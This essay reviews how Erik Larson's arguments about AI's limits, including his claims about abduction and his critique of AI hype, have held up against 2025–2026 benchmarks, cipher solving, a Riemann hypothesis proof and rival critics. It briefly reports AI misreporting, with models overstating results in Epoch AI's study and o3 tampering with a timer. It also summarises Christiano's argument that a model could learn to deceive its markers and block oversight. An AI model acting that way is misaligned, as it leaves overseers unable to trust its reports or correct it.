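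Larson's vocabulary had changed by then. In September 2025 he republished a 2016 essay arguing that AI is "still just automation", and told readers of Mind Matters that it remained true. The title of another of his Mind Matters pieces that month repeats the point but also describes "wide AI" as a genuine advance. If that is right, AI's reliance on induction does not limit it to narrow tasks.

Larson could reply that today's models aren't purely inductive, since developers also train them by trial and error and let them search for answers. But he had said those methods wouldn't be enough either. He told TechTalks, "Search won't scale into commonsense or abductive inference without a revolution", and wrote in the book that combinations of deduction and induction were "always doomed to fail" at open-ended tasks such as understanding language.

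### What happened to the Winograd schemas?

Hector Levesque kept Winograd's paired sentences because they make the test hard to cheat on. A simple rule such as "choose the nearest noun" gets one sentence of each pair right and the other wrong, so it scores about 50 per cent, the same as guessing.

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes how quickly this defence failed. In 2011 the language researcher Ed Hovy said that a smart graduate student could probably solve the problem. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system to do much better than chance. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced a harder set of sentences, on which people score 94 per cent, and *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) gives the first strong results on it.

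| Date | Test | Best machine score reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Winograd competition | 58% |
| May 2019 | Standard set of 273 sentences | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | Standard set of 273 sentences | 90.1% |
| By April 2020 | WinoGrande | 79.1% |
| March 2023 | WinoGrande (GPT-4, reported by OpenAI) | 87.5% |

Most of this happened before Larson's book came out. Kocijan and colleagues, who include the AI critic Gary Marcus, say it doesn't amount to common sense. They print a 2011 email in which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no understanding. A program can sometimes find the right answer from word associations alone. In "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", it can match "it" to "racecar" just because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. According to *WinoWhat*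 (2025), some of the standard sentences had this flaw. Researchers found in 2020 that changing a tense or swapping in a synonym could cause the models to make mistakes.

So the 2019 scores were weak evidence of common sense. Ordinary conversation is better evidence, because users constantly write sentences that nobody has written before. Larson doubted that a machine could learn to hold a conversation from past ones. A language model's basic training comes close to that, though developers add a good deal afterwards.

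Larson was wrong about language, and he concedes this in "After AI", a 2026 post in his newsletter. He writes that Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, took his book and then "impressively went about answering the hard natural language questions" he had offered as "notorious challenges for AI". This alone is not a clean test, because Anthropic may have trained Claude on the book, which contains both the questions and Larson's explanations of them. But anyone can test the models on new sentences of the same kind, and Larson doesn't claim that the models fail on them.

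### Can language models explain things?

*Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 60 papers on abduction in language models. It distinguishes thinking of explanations from choosing between them, and tests models on both.

The best-known test of choosing an explanation is called ART. The model reads the beginning and end of a very short story and picks the more plausible of two middles. In an invented example, a man leaves a loaf on the table and comes back to find only crumbs, and the two options are that his dog ate it or that he bought a new lamp. True Detective is much harder, with long mysteries and clues scattered through them. *Wiring the 'Why'* reports results for GPT-5.4, and *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026), a larger study with the same lead author, reports newer results. The earliest score comes from *Abductive Computational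 Systems* (2025), which recounts the first experiments with ART.

| Who chose | ART | True Detective |
|---|---|---|
| A language model trained for the task, 2020 | 68.9% | – |
| GPT-5.4, April 2026 | 87.2% | 42.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, November 2026 | 94.0% | 73.3% |
| Average person | 91.4% | 47.0% |

*AbductionBench* used only fifty items from each dataset, so Gemini's lead over people on ART comes to one or two stories. Its lead on True Detective is too large to attribute to the small sample, but the mysteries have been public since at least 2023, and a newer model may have been trained on the solutions. The best human solvers also score more than 80 per cent on True Detective. On a third set, of murder puzzles, people averaged 92.1 per cent and GPT-5.4 scored 60.8.

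Models are worse at generating explanations than at choosing between them. When Salimi and colleagues gave models the same ART stories without the two options, the average score fell from 84.5 to 38.2 per cent. On another dataset it fell from 82.8 to 47.5 per cent. This looks like the gap Larson would expect, since a machine that can rank hypotheses may still be unable to generate them.

But the scoring exaggerates the gap. Another language model marked each answer by comparing it with a single reference explanation. If the reference explanation for the crumbs is that the dog ate the loaf, an answer that a hungry child ate it may well be marked wrong, although it is an equally good explanation. The averages also include four models small enough for the researchers to run on their own machines, and none of the eight models was OpenAI's or Anthropic's strongest.

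*Wiring the 'Why'* scores the same task differently, by which of two explanations is judged better. GPT-5.4's explanation beat the one written by a person in 71.3 per cent of the ART comparisons. For stories with surprising endings, it beat crowd workers' explanations 84 per cent of the time, and 61.5 per cent of the time when those explanations had been improved. The judge here too was a language model, which may be biased towards the way other models write. Even so, the results show that the model can produce hypotheses.

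Medical diagnosis gives a cleaner comparison because diseases have names, so it is easy to check whether the right one is on the model's list. Given a list of possible diseases, GPT-5.4 put the right one among its top three 98.7 per cent of the time. When it had to come up with the diseases itself, it did so 63 per cent of the time. The gap is smaller than the one in *AbductionBench*, and 63 per cent is far too high to fit the claim that AI cannot do this.

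*GEAR* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) evaluates hypotheses without reference answers. It has a model propose a set of hypotheses, then checks whether each one fits the observations, whether it also makes meaningful predictions about new cases, and whether the set covers distinct possibilities. This works only where a computer can run the hypothesis as a program, which excludes most of what detectives and doctors do. He and colleagues also used the three measures to train models, and report that these models improved on all three and did better on older tests of abduction. This matters for Larson's argument because, if training can improve abduction, engineers don't need to know how to write it down as rules.

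Larson's view that machine learning is induction also implies that machines should be good at induction and poor at abduction, a prediction that has not held up well. *Wiring the 'Why'* pools scores from three earlier studies and finds a median of 80 per cent for deduction, 42.5 for abduction and 28.8 for induction. The studies used different models and puzzles, so the order may not mean much. But the low induction score does show that a system produced by induction needn't be good at inductive puzzles. If the training method doesn't determine how well a system handles induction, it is hard to see why it should determine how badly the system handles abduction.

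### Do they change their minds?

Peirce thought a guess was only the start of an inquiry, and models seem worse at the rest of the inquiry than at guessing. In one part of *AbductionBench*, a model has to name the group behind a cyberattack. It gets 15 to 25 pieces of evidence over four to six turns and gives an answer after each turn. In 78.5 per cent of 400 runs, the model named the same group every time. Most of the first answers were wrong, but the model had corrected its answer by the last turn in only seven runs.

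Models also did badly at choosing what information to seek. When they acted as doctor to a simulated patient or traced a fault in a computer system, the share of their questions that were relevant fell as they went on. For Gemini 3.8 Flash it fell from 52 to 25 per cent. Part of this decline is a selection effect, because only difficult cases last long enough to have late questions. On the fault-tracing task, the best model found the cause in 10 per cent of cases, and four of the eight models never found it.

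The set-up put the models at a disadvantage, however, because Salimi and colleagues turned off the reasoning that current models normally do before they answer, or minimized it where they couldn't turn it off. They also ran each case only once and give no human scores for comparison. People get stuck on first guesses too. Le Verrier, who correctly predicted Neptune, still believed in the nonexistent planet Vulcan when he died in 1877.

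A smaller result from the same study suggests that extra reasoning will not solve everything. Asking a model to write out its reasoning helped when the answer followed from a chain of premises, but it often made performance worse on open-ended hypotheses. GPT-5.6 Luna's score on one such dataset dropped from 76.7 to 64.7 per cent. Larson has always said that finding a hypothesis is different from working through its consequences, and on these tasks he seems to have a point.

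### Napoleon's general and the Riemann hypothesis

Benchmarks have known answers, which may leak into the training data. In the autumn of 2026 people gave AI a fairer test by using it on unsolved historical ciphers. *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (AFP, October 2026) describes several cases. Carter Church, an engineer, used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said that people using AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September.

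Codebreaking fits Peirce's schema well. A codebreaker sees that one number keeps appearing before what looks like a place name, and suspects that it means "general". If that is right, other passages should start to make sense. There are about 400 trillion trillion ways to scramble a 26-letter alphabet, so a solver has to narrow the possibilities, which Larson thought was a distinctively human skill. Ordinary programs have long been able to do this for simple ciphers by counting letters. Many diplomatic codes are harder because they have separate numbers for syllables, words and names.

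ARC-AGI-3 is a more controlled version of the same idea. It puts the player into small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and even the goal by trial and error. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game, but the leading models scored under 1 per cent. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on one adapted for OpenAI's models. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). Playing these games requires abduction in Larson's sense, and nobody could have given the models the answers in a table of possible causes.

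The most famous case is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. It is written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), quotes Alpöge saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

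A finished proof is entirely deductive, as Larson might object, but finding it can take more than deduction. Peirce distinguished deductions that only draw out what the premises contain from those that need something new, such as the extra line a geometer adds to a diagram. Someone has to guess which line to add, and that takes what Turing called intuition. In this case Alpöge and Claude must have shared the guessing, and it is hard for an outsider to tell how much each contributed to the crucial choice.

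### The method that AI didn't invent

The best evidence for Larson's view comes from *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch asked two models to invent a way of training AI as good as a recent human-designed method that they had not seen. Each could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they had already seen the method and still didn't fully solve the task.

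This is close to what Larson meant by abduction, because no list of candidates existed and the useful idea wasn't in the training data. But the result covers only one task and two models. The models are also being compared with a human method that worked, rather than with those that researchers tried and dropped. Most human specialists given the same problem and budget would presumably fail to match that method too, so a comparison group of specialists would make Epoch AI's result easier to interpret.

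The models may have succeeded on some tasks because wrong guesses were easy to detect. A wrong key turns a cipher into gibberish, Lean rejects a faulty proof, and a bad move in a game gets the player nowhere. A model can therefore make many poor guesses and keep the good one. Testing a guess about a training method takes an expensive experiment, and the results are noisy. In the cyberattack task, nobody told the models they were wrong, and they stuck to their answers. None of these studies was designed to test this explanation, but it fits their results better than the idea that machines can't abduce. People also guess better when they find out quickly whether they were right.

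So Larson's claim about hypotheses is false as he stated it. A weaker version is holding up so far: models are worse at thinking of explanations than at choosing between them, and weakest where explanations are slow to check.

### Does anyone know the path now?

The publisher's summary of Larson's book reads, "In fact, we don't even know where that path might be." The path that led to today's models already existed when he wrote. Eight researchers at Google had published "Attention Is All You Need" in 2017. Earlier networks for language read a sentence one word at a time and tended to lose track of the beginning. With attention, a network can weigh the connections between words wherever they appear. To interpret "they" in the sentence about the councilmen, it can use "refused" and "feared" together, and training adjusts the weight of each connection.

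Larson knew these systems well. When TechTalks interviewed him in 2021, he was working on combining models like GPT-3 with databases of facts to improve search and question answering. He expected a useful tool, but he did not expect companies to get so much further by making the same kind of model bigger. In the book, he wrote that the field would be "stuck in traps" until it had "a fundamental theory of abduction". Five years later, nobody has such a theory, but AI systems can do most of the things he said would require one.

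In "After AI", Larson describes a "quantum jump" in AI's abilities, but he sounds disappointed. He calls the attention mechanism "a tweak" that shouldn't have changed the world as special relativity did. By his account, the advance also required a power grid, all the human writing on the web and a few months' wait. He writes that "we didn't learn anything interesting about ourselves" or about where our intelligence comes from.

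Larson and many others believed that a machine would need knowledge of city councils and protests, in a form somebody had designed, before it could work out what the pronouns in Winograd's sentences refer to. But a network can learn enough from text to do this. This result doesn't explain how people do it, but it rules out some reasons for thinking the task had to be done in a particular way.

Whether deep learning will lead to human-level AI is still open. Nobody can be certain that a method will get there until it has, so on a strict reading Larson's claim was nearly impossible to refute. But in 2021 he went further and told readers that deep learning was "a dead end", a description that its rapid progress since then counts against. That progress does not refute his main argument, which is that human-level AI is not inevitable. It makes human-level AI more likely, but a shortage of chips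 or a government ban could still stop it.

### From inference to cups

Larson has not settled on one verdict. In August 2025 he published a post titled "Artificial Intelligence Is Still Just Automation", and in November another titled "Actually, We Are In the Technological 'Singularity'", in which he explained that "the prediction window is collapsing". The second post is at least consistent with his earlier view that nobody can foresee inventions.

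Larson's fullest recent argument, in *The Top 5 Misconceptions About AI Right Now* (6 April 2026), is about meaning. He asks how the word "cup" comes to refer to the particular cup on his kitchen table, which philosophers call the grounding problem. Larson thinks engineers have avoided this problem by training models on text and images that people had already connected to the world. Infants learn from far less data because they handle things, drop them and see what happens. A model has only records of other people's contact with cups, and Larson doesn't think more of those records will help.

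Larson now argues that machines' symbols lack a connection to things, whereas his book argued that machines lacked a kind of inference called abduction. A system could be excellent at abduction even if its symbols had no connection to things. The new argument is closer to William Hasselberger's criticism of the book.

Larson predicts from this that models will do worse when a physical situation is slightly unfamiliar, such as an object balanced in an odd way or a container with an unusual opening. He reports no test of this. Results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that models can cope with unfamiliar rules, but its games are on a screen and don't involve physical objects. Larson also says that robots and self-driving cars don't work, but his claim about cars is hard to reconcile with the fact that people ride in Waymo's taxis.

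Larson implies that the remedy is a system that acts on the world, ties its symbols to stable objects and revises them when something goes wrong. Robotics laboratories are trying to build such a system. Larson therefore has a better idea than he had in 2021 of where the path to human-level AI might be, although he would say that nobody has a theory of how such a system would work.

*Augmented Human Intelligence*, Larson's next book, written with Ng, will argue that developers should build AI to support human judgement rather than to act alone, according to the publisher's description. The description still says that most leading models rely on "statistical induction at scale" and have no grasp of meaning or purpose. The book has been delayed more than once. An early trade listing gave 27 October 2026, Larson wrote in "After AI" that it would now be January, and an American bookshop lists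 it for 11 May 2027.

### Which defence survives?

One defense of Larson is that machines get the right answers by a process unlike ours. This is very probably true. Children learn to talk without first reading most of the web, and Larson remarks in "After AI" that human intelligence is "not like a frontier model". His subtitle's claim that computers can't think the way we do would then still hold. But he wrote the book to explain why machines would fail at conversation and common sense. If they succeed by other means, the difference matters to psychologists and philosophers, though it no longer helps anyone predict what AI will be unable to do.

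Another defence is that AI's apparent reasoning comes from the people who wrote its training data. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and his co-authors (2025) argue that language models don't reason abductively but appear to, because the human texts they learn from are full of explanations. They add that the models can't check whether an explanation is true. A Microsoft Research blog post draws on the philosopher Edmund Husserl to make a related suggestion, that AI systems may work because they rely on structures rooted in human cognition.

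There must be a lot of truth in this defence, since a model that had never read an explanation would hardly be good at giving them. But people also learn to explain things from parents, teachers and detective stories, and a plumber's diagnosis is still considered her own. The defence also can't explain solutions that were in no text, such as the plain meaning of the 1809 letter. Wolfgang Pietsch argues that language models do more than recombine their training data, because they infer general laws and use them to produce word sequences that the data doesn't contain. Models can now check their work by running an experiment or submitting a proof to Lean, although Epoch AI's models still overstated what they had found.

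A larger problem is that Larson can't use this defence, because he held that abduction doesn't reduce to induction and that no amount of data would produce it. If a system learns to abduce by predicting human text, then an inductive method has produced abduction, and the central argument of his book is wrong. To keep that argument, he would have to say that the models aren't performing abduction even when they solve a cipher nobody could read, and he would need a definition of abduction that doesn't depend on whether a human or a machine is doing it.

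Neither defence makes the book's argument about inference convincing. Larson has a stronger case when he says that models are still poor at some kinds of discovery, which is a claim about particular systems at a particular time. An experiment like Epoch AI's could test that claim again with each new model, if the researchers choose a method invented after the model's training ended and give human specialists the same budget.

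## Is exaggeration about AI itself a social cost?

Larson thinks the belief that machines will soon do our thinking harms science and culture even if no such machine arrives, because people act on the belief now. Crawford similarly objects to describing AI as a kind of magic, and later critics say that even warnings of catastrophe help to sell it. The charge of hype is easy to prove against some products, but much harder when it depends on AI never doing what its makers predicted.

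### Megabuck science

In his last chapter, *The End of Science?*, Larson borrows the phrase "megabuck science" from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals. Wiener worried in the early 1950s that governments and large companies had come to prefer big managed projects to individual research, and he saw in this preference "a distrust of the individual".

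His reasoning was partly economic. Nobody can predict a new idea, so investing in one early looks like a bad bet, and its value becomes clear only much later. Larson adds that belief in coming superintelligence makes the problem worse. If people expect machines to do the thinking, they have little reason to fund or admire those who think for themselves, and scientists become technicians who look after supercomputers. He expects this to hold back AI too, because a theory of general intelligence would have to come from the kind of person this culture discourages.

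Larson argued that money was going to the wrong place because little went to exploring paths to human-level AI, compared with uses of deep learning such as playing games. His complaint depended on his view that deep learning was a dead end, so it is much less convincing now that deep learning has produced general-purpose models. American investors put roughly $286 billion into AI in 2025, according to ICWA's *Who serves whom?*.

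Larson is more tentative about culture. He borrows the investor Peter Thiel's question of whether innovation is slowing because of a "derangement of the culture" or because people have already found the good ideas. He admits there is evidence for both but says he favours the first. But the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that research had been getting less productive for decades. Keeping computer chips improving at the usual rate took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. That decline began long before the current excitement about AI, so hype can't be the main cause.

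Wiener's suspicion of big projects has better support. In 2019 Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They found that small teams were more likely to disrupt a field with new ideas, while large teams tended to develop existing ones.

### A human brain in ten years

Larson's main example is the Human Brain Project, a European effort that the neuroscientist Henry Markram led at first. In a 2009 TED talk, Markram said he could simulate an entire human brain on supercomputers within ten years. Scientists could then test treatments on the simulation instead of on animals or patients, as the film-maker Noah Hutton recalls in Scientific American. Markram said that if the project succeeded, he would send TED a hologram to talk to the audience. Orbiter's *Unfulfilled Promises* reports that ten years later he had not succeeded.

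In 2013 the European Commission picked the project as one of two research programmes, each with a planned budget of €1 billion. The next year hundreds of neuroscientists protested in an open letter after the project's leaders cut cognition research from its core. Mediators largely agreed with the critics. Markram lost control in 2015, and the project turned to building databases and software for other researchers. It ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million.

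The Human Brain Project never produced the simulation of a human brain that Markram promised. In 2015 his group published a digital reconstruction of a small piece of rat cortex with about 31,000 neurons, and a human brain has nearly 2.8 million times as many. Mind Matters quotes Hutton on the magnificent films of simulated rat tissue and the "definite lack of progress" towards a human brain. The project did produce useful results, namely a detailed atlas of the human brain and computer models of individual patients' brains, which doctors have been testing as a guide to where epileptic seizures start.

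Larson is right that the promise was absurd, and the scientists who protested agreed with him that the project had neglected theory. He is less convincing when he blames AI mythology. Markram was selling a simulation built from biological data, which is different from claiming that computers would soon think. The rivals for the money included a plan to simulate human society, so if the Human Brain Project had lost, the billion euros would probably have gone to another huge computing project rather than to small-scale theory.

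Data-heavy science can also succeed. As The India Forum (2025) points out, AI brought major advances on the protein-folding problem, and its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Their model learned from roughly 170,000 protein structures that other scientists had worked out, often one at a time, over about fifty years. It predicts a protein's shape very well but doesn't supply a theory of how the protein folds, so Larson could still say that something is missing.

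A study of 41 million papers, published in *Nature* in January 2026, provides better evidence for his worry about science. RealClearBooks' *The Real Reason Science Is Broken* (2026) reports that scientists who used AI tools published three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics shrank by nearly 5 per cent, and researchers' engagement with one another's work fell by 22 per cent. A plausible reason is that AI needs data, so its users choose subjects that already have plenty.

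Five per cent is a modest narrowing, and the study measures the use of AI rather than hype about it. Scientists who adopt new tools may also be more ambitious to begin with. Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett had similarly warned in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024) that scientists could come to produce more while understanding less.

### Enchanted determinism

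Crawford's version of the complaint comes from *Enchanted Determinism*, a 2020 paper she wrote with Alexander Campolo. They noticed that people describe deep learning as magical and beyond explanation, yet trust it to detect someone's identity or feelings accurately. DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis said in 2017 that the company's chess program played in an "almost alien" way. Sellers of emotion recognition, meanwhile, present its output as a measurement.

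The sociologist Max Weber thought modern science had disenchanted the world, because people came to believe they could in principle explain and calculate everything. Campolo and Crawford argue that deep learning has made the world seem enchanted again, even though it works by calculation. This lets its makers sell a system as accurate and, if it harms someone, say that nobody could have known what it would do. In *Atlas of AI* Crawford also writes of an "aura of immateriality and inevitability", a phrase Beer quotes in *AI as extraction (part 2)*.

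Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, makes the related point that everyday statements that an AI system "decided" something draw attention away from the company or public authority that bought the system and put it to use. Rehak is less reliable on what AI can do, since he counts even large language models as systems made for one domain.

The arrest of Robert Williams fits the theory well. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested him in front of his two young daughters because a search of 49 million photos had matched his driving licence to a thief on a security camera. The detectives didn't acknowledge the mistake until he held the printed image beside his face. He did get somebody to answer for the error, but it took more than four years. In 2024 Detroit settled with him for $300,000 and agreed that its officers would no longer arrest people based on a face match alone.

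However, the mystery is partly real. Researchers often can't say why a large network gave a particular answer, and it is honest of them to admit it. A system can also be accurate even if no one can explain it. Biologists trust predicted protein structures because they can compare them with structures measured in a laboratory. Williams needed a police officer to look at the two faces, which didn't require understanding the software. Campolo and Crawford's best point is therefore about people trusting systems that haven't been tested.

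### *The AI Con*

In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily M. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna go further than Crawford or Larson, calling artificial intelligence "a con" and objecting to the term itself. They prefer to talk about automation, which they divide into five kinds: making decisions, classifying, recommending, transcribing or translating, and generating text or images. A customer who sees a chatbot answer questions fluently may assume that software for setting bail has the same intelligence, because salesmen call both AI.

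This is good advice for anyone buying software. A court will do better to ask what exactly a program automates, and how often it gets that task wrong, than to ask whether the program is intelligent. But a single language model can now do most of the things on Bender and Hanna's list, so grouping them under the term "AI" is less arbitrary than it was.

To show that hype does harm, Bender and Hanna describe cases in which, they say, somebody oversold an automated system, people believed the claims, and someone got hurt. The case of the lawyer Steven Schwartz fits this pattern. In 2023 he filed a legal brief citing precedents that ChatGPT had invented, and a court fined him. But they also include the British A-level grades of 2020, which the exams regulator calculated with a statistical formula based partly on each school's past results. No technology company had sold the formula as intelligent.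 In another case, a professor in Texas asked ChatGPT whether it had written his students' essays, accepted its answer that it had, and withheld the whole class's grades. His mistake was using a chatbot for something it couldn't do. Bender and Hanna acknowledge that where a story of hype doesn't fit their pattern, the harm is mostly "either diffuse or undocumented".

Reviewers have complained about what the book leaves out. The India Forum calls it inexplicable that the book discusses AI in science without mentioning the Nobel-winning work on proteins. LLRX's *Book Review* (2025) agrees that the book identifies real problems, such as the energy data centres use and the loss of in-person mentoring, but finds that it falls short of an objective analysis.

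Larson reviewed Bender and Hanna's The AI Con for the Los Angeles Review of Books in October 2025. In an extract on the book's website, he writes that the fight over AI is also about "language, labor, and the stories we choose to tell about the future". The last part of his own book makes a similar point. In "After AI" the following year, though, he included Bender and Hanna in a "resistance movement". He called the movement well-meaning but saw no point in taking it seriously, because nearly everyone who writes now uses a language model. He compared its efforts to telling people to give up sugary drinks while continuing to advertise them.

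### The reverse centaur

Cory Doctorow, a Canadian novelist and digital rights campaigner, published *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* in June 2026. He uses "centaur" to mean a person whom technology makes more capable, like a driver in a car. A reverse centaur has to serve the machine, like a delivery driver who can't stop for the toilet because software sets the pace. Front Porch Republic's *LLMs as the Worst of Both Worlds* (2026) agrees that most current uses of language models turn people into reverse centaurs.

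Doctorow thinks hype matters because of how much investors have paid. ICWA's reviewer explains that companies can justify trillion-dollar valuations only if AI transforms the whole economy, so they need to keep people believing that it will. Employers then buy automation to replace staff and find that it doesn't do the job. Doctorow doesn't oppose the technology itself. Pennisi, in *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, quotes him saying that he has no moral objection to brainstorming with AI, and notes that he transcribes recordings with a model on his own computer.

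### Is the end of the world a sales pitch?

*The AI Con* opens with a meeting in Washington in late 2023, where Senator Chuck Schumer asked his guests for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will bring catastrophe. Their answers ranged from 0 to 90 per cent. Bender and Hanna call this language "a ruse" that keeps people in awe of the technology and distracts them from harms already happening. Doctorow also regards hype and doom as parts of the same sales pitch, because a product that could end the world would have to be very powerful. His main example is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

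There are reasons to suspect the companies. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A month later *TIME* reported that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act. In *They Are Brilliant Plagiarists, Tireless Bullshitters, and Persuasive Imposters* (2025), an essay on *The AI Con* and another book, James Gleick points out that Elon Musk declared AI a threat to the survival of humanity and then announced a company to build it.

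But a warning about AI can benefit companies that sell AI and still be true, so it should be judged on the evidence. Some people who warn about AI have none to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. Yudkowsky and Soares work for a nonprofit institute and want governments to ban the building of superintelligence, which a company selling AI would be unlikely to request. They do sell a book, but so do Bender, Hanna and Doctorow.

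The fear is also much older than the product. Wiener, whom Larson admires for seeing the damage that hype would do, wrote in *Science* in 1960 about machines that act too fast for us to interfere, which no company was then selling. He warned that with such a machine "we had better be quite sure" that its purpose is the one we really want.

Larson rejects talk of doom for a different reason. He says there is "no evidence whatsoever" for machines coming alive, in a book review quoted in Mind Matters' *Erik J. Larson Reviews Sobering Recent Book on AI Shaping Society* (2025). He thinks the story of an AI apocalypse persists because it draws on old myths, and that even its most technical versions involve attributing minds to machines.

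### What the researchers are afraid of

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Forbes Australia reported the lecture that month in *'Sock puppets'*. At the same event Hinton said that superintelligence is closer than expected and that we don't know how to control it.

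Christiano's worry begins with training, in which developers reward a model when its work gets a high score. The score usually reflects good work, but work that only looks good to the marker can also score highly, so a model can learn to deceive the marker. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 sometimes tampered with the timer when it was supposed to make a program run faster. For a far more capable model, the most reliable way to keep its scores high might be to stop people from checking or correcting it.

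This argument requires only a system that is very good at getting what its training rewarded. The machine doesn't have to be alive or hate anyone, so Larson's objection doesn't apply. Calling the argument a ruse doesn't answer it either.

Still, rigging a timer is far from taking over. The argument describes how things could go wrong, but it doesn't establish how likely that is or when it would happen. Hinton's past predictions are also a reason to be cautious about dates. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still need radiologists. Bender and Hanna are right that nobody calculates p(doom) from data. But experts' answers range from 0 to 90 per cent, and that disagreement doesn't justify settling on zero.

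### Do future dangers crowd out present harms?

Bender and Hanna's charge of distraction is a claim about people's attention. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested it in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. People who read about catastrophic risks became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. They also remained more concerned about these immediate harms than about catastrophe. The experiments can't show how parliaments divide their time or how foundations divide their money, and the two kinds of risk could still compete there.

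Eye magazine quotes a sharper version of the charge from later in *The AI Con*, where Bender and Hanna say that people who are really concerned about humanity's future should be working as hard as possible to cut carbon emissions. That is a reason to act on climate change, but people can worry about AI as well, and someone who knows how to test AI models may be more useful doing that.

Lawmakers have already dealt with present and future harms together. The European Union's AI Act bans emotion recognition at work and makes the developers of the most powerful models assess large-scale risks. The official code of practice for those developers lists loss of control among those risks. Some remedies also apply to both kinds of harm. Letting outsiders test a system before its release and requiring its maker to report serious incidents may catch a face-matching program that gets Black people arrested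 or a model that deceives its testers.

### Which claims were false?

These claims turned out differently from one another, and calling them all hype obscures that. Gleick's essay lists several of them as grandiosity in need of correction, but not all of those needed correcting.

| Claim | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The language model Galactica can summarise research papers and solve maths problems | Meta, November 2022 | False as advertised: it made up citations, and the demo lasted three days |
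| A "robot lawyer" can replace a human one | DoNotPay, a legal services company | Unfounded: an American regulator said the company had never tested this |
| A machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years | The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, 1970 | Wrong by decades |
| A simulated human brain in ten years | Henry Markram, 2009 | Wrong |
| AI smarter than any human by about the end of 2025 | Elon Musk | Wrong about the date |
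| AI that proves unsolved theorems and writes difficult software from scratch, perhaps by 2026 | Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | Right |
| AI that outdoes Nobel prizewinners in most fields, perhaps by 2026 | Dario Amodei | Not established |

The charge of hype is strongest against claims about products already on sale, because the seller could have tested those claims and the customer lost money or was misled. Later improvements in models don't excuse DoNotPay, whose customers were paying for the program that existed at the time.

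Forecasts are harder to judge. Minsky and Markram were overconfident, and people who relied on their forecasts made bad plans. Amodei's forecast about theorems and software also sounded extravagant when he made it, but it came true. That doesn't prove his evidence was good, since a lucky guess can also come true. But it does show that a forecast isn't hype just because it sounds like science fiction or because the forecaster has something to sell.

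Critics can go beyond the evidence too. Bender and Hanna joked in 2025 that self-driving cars are "perpetually just around the corner", though Waymo had been selling rides in them for years. *"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile reply to their book, admitted that AI still couldn't handle long tasks or use a mouse properly, but said that progress on both was extremely rapid, which better matched what happened over the following year.

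### How strong is the evidence of harm?

Courts have produced the clearest record, because judges write down their complaints. By the end of 2025, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had collected more than 500 cases worldwide in which someone submitted AI-invented material to a court. These cases are good evidence that people trusted chatbots too much, but they can't show how much of that trust came from companies' claims and how much from chatbots' fluent writing.

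Companies have also overestimated AI. Quillette's *The Modern Mythology of AI*, a review of Doctorow's book, says that some have rehired workers they had dismissed. Commonwealth Bank of Australia, for example, announced in July 2025 that a voice bot would replace 45 staff, then reversed the decision within weeks because it still needed them. Such cases are few, and they don't show how often companies make this mistake. The most quoted figure comes from a 2025 report by MIT's NANDA project, which found that 95 per cent of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. The report relied largely on 52 interviews and 153 survey responses, and looked for measurable profit soon after the trial stage, a test that many ordinary software projects would fail.

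Some evidence also suggests that people lose skills when they use AI. In a 2025 study of four Polish clinics, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies done without AI before the clinics introduced an AI assistant. Afterwards, the rate in colonoscopies done without it fell to 22.4 per cent. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop. If AI did cause it, exaggeration wasn't to blame. The doctors probably came to depend on the assistant because it worked, and more modest claims about it wouldn't have prevented that.

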